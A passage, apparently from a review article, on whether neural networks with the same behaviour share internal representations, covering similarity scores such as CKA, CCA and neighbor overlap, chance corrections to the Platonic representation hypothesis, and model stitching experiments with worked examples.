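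Another difficulty in applying the result to language models is that Nelson and colleagues measure the stretching between the chosen layer and the final activations, but equal probabilities fix the final activations only up to an invertible linear map. Suppose the last block of each of two models passes its input on unchanged, and the second model's final activations are a sheared copy of the first's, with label vectors that compensate. The models give equal probabilities and both last blocks preserve distances exactly, but the activations entering those blocks differ by a shear, not a rotation. Measuring the stretching to the logits would avoid this problem, because equal probabilities fix an input's logits up to a constant added to all of them.

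## Do similarity scores show that networks converge?

If two networks produce the same outputs, this constrains their final layers far more than their earlier ones, so the evidence that earlier layers converge comes mostly from similarity scores. The strength of that evidence depends on which differences each score ignores.

### How the main scores work

Let X and Y be two layers' representations of the same N inputs, with one row per input. We subtract each unit's average activation so that every column has a mean of zero. As before, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

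Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of each layer's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until it has D pairs, where D is the number of units in the narrower layer. The usual score is the mean of the pairs' correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_D)/D.

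Linear CKA needs no fitting:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that the numerator of CKA equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two matrices, each read as one long list of numbers.

Procrustes distance measures what remains after the best rotation or reflection Q of one layer onto the other:

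d = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q.

If we first scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, d² ranges from 0 to 2.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two layers by listing the distances between all pairs of inputs in each layer and correlating the two lists. A common version correlates only the ranks of the distances.

Nearest-neighbor overlap compares two layers by listing, for each input, the k inputs with the closest activations in each layer. The score is the share of neighbors that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs.

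### One pair of layers, five answers

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, and the inputs A, B, C and D have activations (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Rescaling the second unit by a factor of ten changes the activations to (4, 20), (4, 0), (0, 20) and (0, 0) without changing the output.

| Score | Changes it ignores, besides shifts | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
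| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.28 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, after scaling | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.77 (0 is a perfect match) |
| RSA with ranks | The same, plus any distortion that keeps the order of all distances | 0.5 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | The same, plus anything else that preserves each input's nearest neighbor | 0 |

For CKA, subtracting the means leaves columns of ±2 and ±1 in the first layer, and ±2 and ±10 in the second. XᵀY then has diagonal entries 16 and 40, so the numerator is 16² + 40² = 1,856. The denominator is √272 × √160,256, or about 6,602. For neighbor overlap, A's nearest neighbor is B before the rescaling and C afterwards, and the nearest neighbor of every other input also changes.

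A researcher using CCA would find no representational freedom in this pair, while one using neighbor overlap would find no agreement. Ideally, a score for ReLU layers would be invariant to rescaling of single units but not, like CCA, to every invertible linear map. However, Kornblith and colleagues note that a score invariant to both rotations and separate rescalings must be invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list a variant of CKA designed for the function-preserving changes of ReLU layers.

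CKA is a better match for the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, where the main known symmetry is rotation. At the final layer, the representations of two networks with equal output probabilities can differ by any invertible linear map, so a low CKA there need not mean that the outputs differ.

Kornblith and colleagues prefer CKA to CCA for general use, partly because CCA fails in layers with more units than inputs. They also argue that training is sensitive to linear changes, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. They found that networks trained from different random weights agree on their most variable directions, which CCA weights no more heavily than the least variable ones.

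### The evidence for convergence

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether a similarity score could match the layers of two networks trained from different random starting weights. CKA reliably paired corresponding layers, even in networks of different widths, where earlier scores failed. They also found that wider networks learned more similar representations, and that early layers, but not later ones, were similar in networks trained on different datasets.

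The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis covers many more kinds of models. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using neighbor overlap on photographs of places. Models that did well on a broad set of other vision tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Each vision model processed the images, and each language model processed the captions. The score was the overlap between the ten nearest neighbors of an image and those of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it aligned with the vision models.

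The overlap reached only 0.16, so on average an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbors. Random lists would share about 0.1 neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from full overlap is noise or a real difference.

This trend is only indirect evidence about representational freedom. A vision model and a language model take different inputs and produce different outputs, so their alignment doesn't show how far networks with the same behavior can differ.

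### Checking scores against behavior

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores track differences in what networks can do. They chose one representation as a reference, then ranked the others by their distance from it according to the score and, separately, by how much their functional behavior differed from it. If a score is good, the two rankings should be similar.

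*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) explains two of the tests. In the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from a representation, which lowers the accuracy of a probe trained on it, and checked whether the similarity score reflected the loss. In the specificity test, corresponding layers of different networks should score as most alike, because probes work about equally well on them. A third set of tests used accuracy on unusual data. CKA and CCA often did poorly. In one case that Klabunde and colleagues describe, CKA stayed high after accuracy had fallen by more than 15%.

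CKA can miss such a loss because it squares the variance in each direction. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 10 and 20 directions with variance 1. Deleting the 20 small directions removes two thirds of the total variance, but the CKA between the old and new layers is still √(100/120), or about 0.91. Even a refitted probe could not recover a property that only those 20 directions encoded. Procrustes distance does not square the variances, so it shows a much larger change, with a squared distance of 0.85.

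CKA can also fall when behavior stays the same. Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can often change CKA substantially without much effect on a network's function, a result that Klabunde and colleagues also discuss. For example, suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated, equally variable units and 100 inputs, and we add a unit that has zero outgoing weights and is active for only one input. As that activation grows, the CKA between the old and new layers falls toward about 0.03 for a typical choice of input, while the output stays the same. The overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbors in the old and new layers stays near 0.99 on average, because only the neighbor lists that contained that one input change.

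A score also has sampling error. Insulla and colleagues bound this error for a version of CKA without centering. With 1,024 inputs, their bound guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the measured value is no more than 0.34 above the true one. The actual error may be much smaller.

### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated layers can have a high CKA simply because they are wide. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling which input in one layer goes with which in the other:

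√(P₁P₂) / (N − 1),

where P₁ and P₂ are the layers' effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and 300 effective dimensions in each layer, CKA would average 0.29 by chance. For neighbor overlap, the chance level is k/(N − 1), whatever the width.

The number of layers can inflate scores too. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher even if the models are unrelated.

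Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the pairing many times, repeat the whole analysis after each shuffle, including the search for the highest score, and find a threshold that few shuffled results exceed. They then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

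Shi and colleagues argue that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers where the models match best. If the highest CKA rises from 0.30 for a small model to 0.40 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the corrected score falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

They compared four families of language models with 17 vision models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

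| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. A version of CKA whose chance level is zero in every layer also avoided the problem, and the correction shifted its trends by at most 0.06.

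These results reopen the question but don't establish convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Preprocessing can also reverse the trend. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With clipping, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the score that survives Gröger and colleagues' correction depends on preprocessing.

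### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Neighbor overlap also has a weakness. Among 1,024 varied images, an image's nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, both models may match them for lack of anything closer. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million image–caption pairs, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbors between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

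When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbors to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Shi and colleagues explain that a fixed number of neighbors covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so the fall in overlap comes at least partly from a finer comparison. When they made the collection four times as large, the typical overlap fell to about 45% of its original value for vision–language pairs, 75% for pairs of vision models, and 99% for Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. Of the three groups, the Pythia models are the closest to a fixed behavior, and their agreement extends to fine distinctions.

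The trend between capability and alignment has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than the newer models' own average did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text.

Short captions omit much of what an image shows, so Koepke and colleagues also tried captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions raised vision–language similarity, but the gain leveled off by 250 words. Vision–language similarity was 83–92% of the similarity between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. When the researchers kept only the three most important directions of each representation, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Vision and language models therefore share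 a coarse layout, which dominates CKA, but arrange the details differently.

Some of that disagreement may come from noise in the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) compares this noise to measurement error, which weakens the correlation between two variables. A model that is more sensitive to a caption's exact wording can score lower even if it represents the scene equally well. In two datasets, correcting for this changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of the trend with scale.

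### Similarity depends on the reader

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, propose defining similarity by what a reader of limited power can extract. Let V be the set of functions the reader may use. For a property Y and activations Z, let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average prediction loss that any function in V can achieve. The usable information is the improvement over predicting Y without the activations:

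I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

In the four-input example, suppose the property is whether exactly one of the two units is active, which is true for B and C and false for A and D. The activations determine the answer, so an unrestricted reader can extract one bit. A linear classifier can do no better than assign a probability of 50% to every input, so the usable information for linear readers is zero.

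Two representations are functionally similar for a task if, once the reader has either one, the other adds no usable information about the task. They are representationally similar if, once the reader has either one, the other adds no usable information about the input itself. With a suitable set of readers, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Functional similarity on one task does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about the task and discard different details of the input. Functional similarity on a detailed task does guarantee it on any coarser version of that task. For example, two representations that are functionally similar for telling apart 100 kinds of object are also functionally similar for sorting those objects into 20 broader groups.

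Almudévar and Ortega measure representational similarity by fitting the best map from a set of allowed maps, V, in each direction between two representations and computing the share of variance it explains. The score is the lower of the two results. For the four-input pair, the score is 1 if V includes every linear map plus a shift, and 0.38 if V allows only rotation, scaling and shifting. If V allows no adjustment, the prediction error exceeds the variance and the score is negative. Refitting a linear probe corresponds to the first case, and keeping the probe fixed corresponds to the last.

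They tested these relations in 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. More flexible maps gave higher similarity in every comparison. Pairs with nearly perfect representational similarity almost always had high functional similarity, meaning that replacing one network's layer with the other's preserved more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also had high functional similarity.

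In the fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked how well one layer could reconstruct another through rotation and scaling, with an R² of 0.937. The R² was 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA, which drops a layer's least variable directions before applying CCA. CKA and the reconstruction score can still differ widely for a particular pair. In the example with 20 deleted directions, CKA is 0.91, but the reconstruction score is only 0.33. The experiments didn't include transformers.

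### What one can infer about the size of the set

Theiss and colleagues found that a wide ReLU network's similarity matrix can vary greatly while its function stays the same. A high similarity score between two trained networks therefore reflects how training selects among the possible representations, not how few the function allows.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated this selection with linear autoencoders. With unlimited data, every run learned the same function. Without weight decay, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA, because each run kept an imbalance from its starting weights. With weight decay, runs trained on different samples agreed reliably once each had at least 4,096 examples. High scores across many seeds can therefore support predictions about another run of the same training procedure, but not about a different procedure or an attacker who searches for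 unusual activations.

A low score can show that the set is large if the two networks behave the same. In the idle unit example, the two networks have identical outputs but a CKA near 0.03. How much such a difference matters depends on what reads the representation, since a probe that ignores the idle unit gives the same result on both networks. The low scores between vision and language models don't show that the set is large, because those models don't share a behavior.

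None of the five scores in the table can show that a probe fitted to one network will work unchanged on another, because rotating a layer's activations doesn't change any of the scores. CCA comes closest to showing whether a linear probe would work after refitting. If every canonical correlation is 1 and the layers have equal rank, each layer is a linear function of the other on the measured inputs, so refitting can restore any linear probe's results on those inputs. This is informative only when there are many more inputs than units.

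## Does a successful stitch show that two networks represent the same thing?

Similarity scores compare two networks' activations without checking whether either network could use the other's. Stitching tests this by joining the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained map.

### How stitching works

Let h₁(x) be the sender's activations at the chosen layer, and let g₂ be the function computed by the receiver's remaining layers. The stitched network is g₂(T(h₁(x))), where T is usually a linear map plus a shift. The experimenter freezes every weight in both networks and trains only T. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and T applies the same map at every position. In a transformer, T applies the same map to every token. T can therefore recombine the numbers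 at one position but can't move information between positions.

The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error. If the receiver gets 5% of test images wrong and the stitched network 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less counts as full success.

Without T, the test would fail for trivial reasons, since even reordering the sender's units would give the receiver useless input. Retraining the receiver's layers along with T would make the test too easy to pass. When Bansal and colleagues tried this, they could not tell a trained sender from an untrained one by the result.

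*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method. The receiver was AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced its first layers with those of each of three other networks in turn and trained the map on ImageNet photographs. AlexNet's own error was 43%, and the combined networks' error was above 99% without a map.

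| Last layer taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on scenes | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first layer was fully interchangeable, even when the network supplying it had learned to recognize places instead of objects. At the fifth layer, stitching from the network trained on places added 22 points of error. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic image codes and later ones are more specific to the task.

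### Why success looked like similarity

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random starting weights, using six architectures that included a 164-layer network and a vision transformer. When they stitched the two networks in a pair together at any layer, the result lost at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results.

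They also stitched networks trained in very different ways. Self-supervised networks learn features from unlabeled images and use labels only to train a final linear classifier. On ImageNet, the penalty for stitching such networks into an ordinary supervised one was at most 5 points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, it was at most 3 points, although CKA between corresponding layers was as low as 0.35. Even a sender trained only to tell animals from objects had early layers that worked as well as normal ones in a ten-class receiver.

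Stitching layers from a better network into a weaker one improved the weaker network, as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts if better networks have better features. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images lowered the error of one trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network lowered the error of a narrow one, but not the reverse.

Bansal and colleagues take a successful stitch to mean that two networks have similar representations, because a linear map is too simple to learn the task by itself. If the stitch works, the sender's layer must already contain the information the receiver uses. They argue that stitching would fail between two networks with very different internals. As a control, they used untrained senders, which produced large penalties at later layers.

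In parallel work, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They tested pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights and could stitch every pair. The worst stitch, after the first layer of a 20-layer network, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy.

The control with untrained senders rules out one alternative, that the map learns the task from scratch. It doesn't rule out that the two networks identify the label from different information. Almudévar and Ortega later proved that stitching can't detect such a difference. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the sender's and receiver's activations and Y is the label, then

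I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, stitched loss − receiver's loss),

where V contains the receiver's remaining layers, alone or preceded by any allowed map. The left side is the usable information about the label that Z₂ adds once the reader has Z₁. A penalty of zero therefore means that the receiver's layer adds nothing about the label. The formula does not involve any other property of the input.

The formula also applies to only one direction of stitching. In many of Almudévar and Ortega's comparisons, stitching worked much better one way than the other, so success in one direction is not enough to show functional similarity.

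### Late layers, colors and noise

If stitching measured similarity, a layer would stitch well into its counterpart and badly into distant layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Stitching* with 16 small CIFAR-10 classifiers, joining every block of layers in each network to every block in each of the others. Late layers from one network stitched well into almost any earlier position in another, including distant ones. Most stitches from an earlier layer into a later position were less accurate.

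The same thing happens inside a single network. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity took an 18-layer classifier with eight blocks and fed the last block's output back in after the first block, so the activations passed through seven blocks a second time. The stitched network kept essentially all of the original accuracy. When they joined the first block to the layers after the eighth, the network kept 40% of the original accuracy, because a linear map can't compute what the seven skipped blocks compute.

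Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might preserve far more detail about the image than researchers had assumed. Or, under what they called the "hacking" hypothesis, the map might give the receiver activations that are unlike its usual ones but still lead to the right answer. They compared the stitched activations with the receiver's own but found no differences large or consistent enough to decide between the two explanations.

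Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew used different information. They placed handwritten digits on colored backgrounds and trained one network to classify the color and another the digit. They then trained the stitching map on images where each digit always had the same background color. At every layer, the stitch from the color network into the digit network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

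The color network's activations might still carry traces of the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches in ten colors and stitched it into a classifier of ordinary grayscale digits, using only color patches to train and test the map. The receiver classified digits with 99.0% accuracy, and the stitched network classified the color patches with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

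They next removed the sender. For each class, they drew one random activation vector and added noise to it to make examples. These clusters represented nothing, but they also stitched into digit classifiers. Smith and colleagues repeated the test on a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, with one random cluster for each of its 1,000 classes, and also tried several real senders. The columns show where the receiver takes over, and the numbers are accuracies in percent.

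| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Ten-class ImageNet into birdsong network | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet network into shape-trained network | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
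| Shape-trained network into ImageNet network | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong network classifies pictures of sound recordings, yet its final layer worked with activations from photographs. The shape-trained network was trained on versions of ImageNet in which texture does not predict the category, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. The ordinary network still stitched into it successfully from the third block on.

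The reverse stitch, from the shape-trained network into the ordinary one, failed at every layer, but this does not show that stitching detected the difference between shape and texture. The map was trained on the altered images, and the shape-trained network itself classified only 56.2% of those correctly, so even a perfect map could hardly have reached the 76.1% standard. Earlier stitching studies would have used a lower standard, the 7.2% of altered images that the ordinary network alone classified correctly, and by that standard this stitch also succeeded.

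### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues propose that these stitches work because the sender's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class. The sender can use any information to form the clusters, as long as a map can move each one to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer.

A layer with two units is enough to show that a stitch can succeed between networks that represent different things. Suppose a sender represents red patches near (1, 0) and green patches near (0, 1), while a receiver classifies activations near (2, 1) as the digit zero and activations near (1, 3) as the digit one. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) maps red to (2, 1) and green to (1, 3), so the stitched network classifies red patches as "zero" and green patches as "one". A slightly different red, at (0.9, 0.1), maps to (1.9, 1.2), which is still close to (2, 1). Swapping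 the matrix's columns would make red patches "one" and green patches "zero" equally well.

The argument extends to any number of classes. If the centers of the sender's clusters are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any chosen targets. The final layer of the ImageNet network has 2,048 activations for 1,000 classes, so randomly chosen centers are almost certain to be linearly independent.

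Three further experiments by Smith and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they widened the noise clusters, and the stitched accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The digit classifier's own accuracy was 98%, so they could produce a success or a failure just by changing how well the clusters separated. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so the map had to turn a seven into an eight. This worked at later layers, even though the activations for a seven and an eight must differ for the network to tell them apart. Finally, an untrained sender achieved 100% accuracy on the color patches, because random layers keep different colors apart.

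The same experiments weaken the inference that a sender has better features if it improves the receiver. On digits with matching background colors, stitching the color-patch network into the digit network before the first block raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. Stitching the digit network into the color-patch network raised accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. The inference would therefore imply that each network has better features than the other. Stitching the digit network into itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so the map itself accounted for some of the improvement. These maps were trained on images with a cue that the receiver had never learned to use. Bansal and colleagues trained their maps on the receiver's own task, which leaves less for the map to add, and the improvement they found from width appeared in only one direction.

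### Early layers are harder to fake

Clustering explains successful stitches at late layers better than those at early layers. In the ImageNet network, random clusters reached only 4–5% accuracy at the first two blocks. But with Lenc and Vedaldi's trained senders, AlexNet lost no accuracy at the first layer and at most 4 points at the second. At that depth, a network has not yet separated the classes and the receiver still has to do most of the classification, so a successful sender presumably has to pass on details of the image itself.

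This matters for the convergence view because its boldest claims about differently trained networks concern early layers. If random noise had stitched into the first ImageNet block as easily as into the fourth, a successful stitch between real networks would not be evidence of shared representations at any depth. Because noise failed to stitch into early layers, successful stitches there could still be evidence, but there are reasons not to rely on them too heavily.

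The failures may partly reflect a weak map or too little training. Smith and colleagues trained each map for 20 passes through the data without tuning, and they suggest that longer training might make some early stitches succeed. The map is also much smaller in early layers. A standard 50-layer network of this kind has 64 channels before its first block and 2,048 at the end, so a map between matching layers has 4,096 weights at the start and about 4.2 million at the end.

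Clusters can also be stitched into early layers when there are few classes. In Balogh and Jelasity's ten-class network, the last block's output worked perfectly well when stitched in after the first block. Smith and colleagues found that two, five or ten noise clusters were easier to stitch into the ImageNet network than 1,000.

The most serious difficulty is that untrained senders had low penalties at early layers in Bansal and colleagues' own control. Those layers also scored as similar to random ones under CKA. A random first layer preserves much of the image, and a linear map can pass this on to the receiver. A good early stitch between two trained networks may therefore show only that neither has discarded much of the image yet. It would be evidence that they learned the same features only if its penalty were clearly lower than an untrained sender's, and there is little room for that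 at the first few layers.

### Matching activations instead of answers

All the misleading stitches so far used task loss matching, which trains the map to make the stitched network give the right answers. Csiszárik and colleagues also tried direct matching, which makes the mapped activations as close as possible to the receiver's without using the answers. If the rows of A and B are the two networks' activations for the same inputs, with B from the receiver, direct matching minimizes ‖AT − B‖². The solution is T = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, so it needs no gradient training.

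Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods on ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they checked which layer each method rated most similar to it. The correct match is the layer itself within one network, and the layer in the same position between two networks. The table gives the share of correct matches.

| Method | Within a convolutional network | Within a transformer | Between convolutional networks | Between transformers |
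|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Under task loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training made this worse because it started from the direct match, which is perfect within one network, and then moved away from it to gain accuracy.

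Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. They used the detectors to score each stitch from 0.5, where the detector can't tell the stitched activations from the receiver's own, to 1, where it separates them completely. Stitching the eighth block into the first scored 1.00, while stitching the first block into itself scored 0.55. Most task-loss stitches between distant layers produced activations that the receiver would never normally have, which supports the hacking hypothesis. With direct matching, stitches with high accuracy also produced normal activations.

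Direct matching also did well in the sensitivity and specificity tests that Ding and colleagues designed for similarity scores. The rank correlation between its accuracy and the differences found by probes ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across the twelve combinations of test, dataset and architecture. But direct matching did little better than chance at matching layers between transformers, the architecture most relevant to language models, and CKA was not much better.

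Direct matching can also be too strict. It treats all errors of the same size alike, although a small error in one direction may ruin the output while an equally small error in another has no effect. In Csiszárik and colleagues' 20-layer networks, direct matching worked well at some layers but failed at others where task loss matching was nearly perfect. A failed direct match therefore doesn't show that the receiver needs something the sender lacks.

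### Matching later layers and invariances

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a compromise between the two methods, called functional latent alignment. It trains the map so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's activations at the chosen layer and at every later layer up to the one before the output. The loss divides each layer's error by the size of the receiver's activations at that layer, then averages the results. An error that later layers suppress therefore counts for less than one that they amplify.

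Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender network on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose color gave away the class. Without the pixel, the sender's accuracy was barely above chance. They then stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary images. The deep layers looked highly similar, even though the sender relied on the pixel and the receiver had learned without it. This held whether they trained the stitch to match labels, the receiver's output probabilities, its activations at one layer, or its activations at all later layers.

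Testing whether the two networks ignore the same things did help. For each training image x, Athanasiadis and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the sender's activations at the chosen layer nearly matched those for x. The rest of the stitched network therefore receives nearly the same input for this new image, x′, as for x. They then trained the map to reproduce what the receiver does on x′, and tested the stitched network on real images.

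If the receiver also responds to x and x′ alike, training on x′ works as well as training on x. If it doesn't, the map learns to reproduce a response that has little to do with x, and the stitched network's outputs differ from the receiver's on real images. The test can't work with labels alone, because x and x′ have the same label and almost the same sender activations, so training would never use the receiver's response to x′.

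With this change, agreement between the pixel-based stitch and the receiver quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Agreement fell in a sensible order, least when the sender was the receiver itself, more when the sender had different starting weights, more again when it was self-supervised, and most when it relied on the pixel. The new test also largely prevented maps from exploiting colored pixels that neither network had seen in training.

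Ordinary stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, are much like normally trained networks. But the invariance test showed clear differences between the two kinds, and more similarity among the resistant networks than in any other pairing.

However, the images x′ start as noise and need not resemble anything in the test set. Two networks could agree on every photograph and still respond differently to such images. The invariance test is therefore closer to a test of whether networks agree on all inputs than of whether they agree on a dataset, and failing it doesn't show that their representations of ordinary photographs differ. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for deciding which version measures similarity correctly. They also found no single best training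 objective, because the objectives that reached higher agreement tended to exploit unseen cues more. Their experiments, like nearly all the stitching evidence, are on image classifiers.

### What success and failure imply about representational freedom

At the last hidden layer, equal behavior guarantees a perfect stitch whatever the representations look like. Suppose two networks have the same logits on a set of inputs. If W₁ and W₂ are their output weights and h₁ and h₂ their last hidden activations, written as columns, then W₁h₁ = W₂h₂ for each input. Choose T = W₂⁺W₁. A pseudoinverse satisfies W₂W₂⁺W₂ = W₂, so

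W₂Th₁ = W₂W₂⁺W₁h₁ = W₂W₂⁺W₂h₂ = W₂h₂.

Two networks can be stitched perfectly in both directions even when their layers encode different information. The two ReLU networks with a hidden symmetry, described earlier, are an example. The first network's activations are identical on two inputs where the second's differ, so no map can recover the second's activations from the first's. But each network's output is just the sum of its activations minus a constant, which is 6 in the first and 10 in the second. So adding 4 to one of the first network's activations gives a perfect stitch into the second on every input, and subtracting 4 from one of the second's activations gives a perfect stitch the other way.

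At earlier layers, matching behavior doesn't guarantee that a stitch will succeed, so a successful stitch does show that the sender's layer still separates the inputs well enough for a linear map and the receiver's remaining layers to predict the labels. It can't show that few representations are compatible with the behavior, because random clusters can also be stitched successfully.

A failure with task loss matching could be more informative than a success. If two networks behave the same but no linear map makes one network's layer usable in the other, then representational freedom at that layer goes beyond rotations, rescalings and every other linear change. Balogh and Jelasity therefore still accept such a failure as evidence that two layers are not similar. The experimenter first has to show that no better map exists, which is difficult because training can stop at a poor one. Csiszárik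 and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the direct match, and when they did, they found no clear failures between networks trained in the same way. The clear failures are between networks trained on different tasks or data, or between layers at very different depths, so they provide little evidence about how far representations can vary once behavior is fixed.

A close direct match is the most useful result for a reader. If Th₁ is close to h₂ on the inputs of interest, a linear probe with weights w that works on the receiver can be reused on the sender with weights Tᵀw, without new labels. A task-loss stitch doesn't guarantee this, because it may produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data.

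## Do trained networks with the same behavior differ inside?

Similarity scores and stitching reduce the comparison of two networks to a single number. In very small networks, researchers can instead take networks with matching behavior and look at what each unit computes, which shows more directly how much of the possible internal variation occurs in trained networks. Their criteria for matching behavior vary from nearly equal outputs over the whole input range to similar error on the training data.

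### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues claim that training fractures representations, and their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's two coordinates, its distance from the center and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's behavior on every pixel. One can also picture each hidden unit by coloring every pixel according to the unit's activation there.

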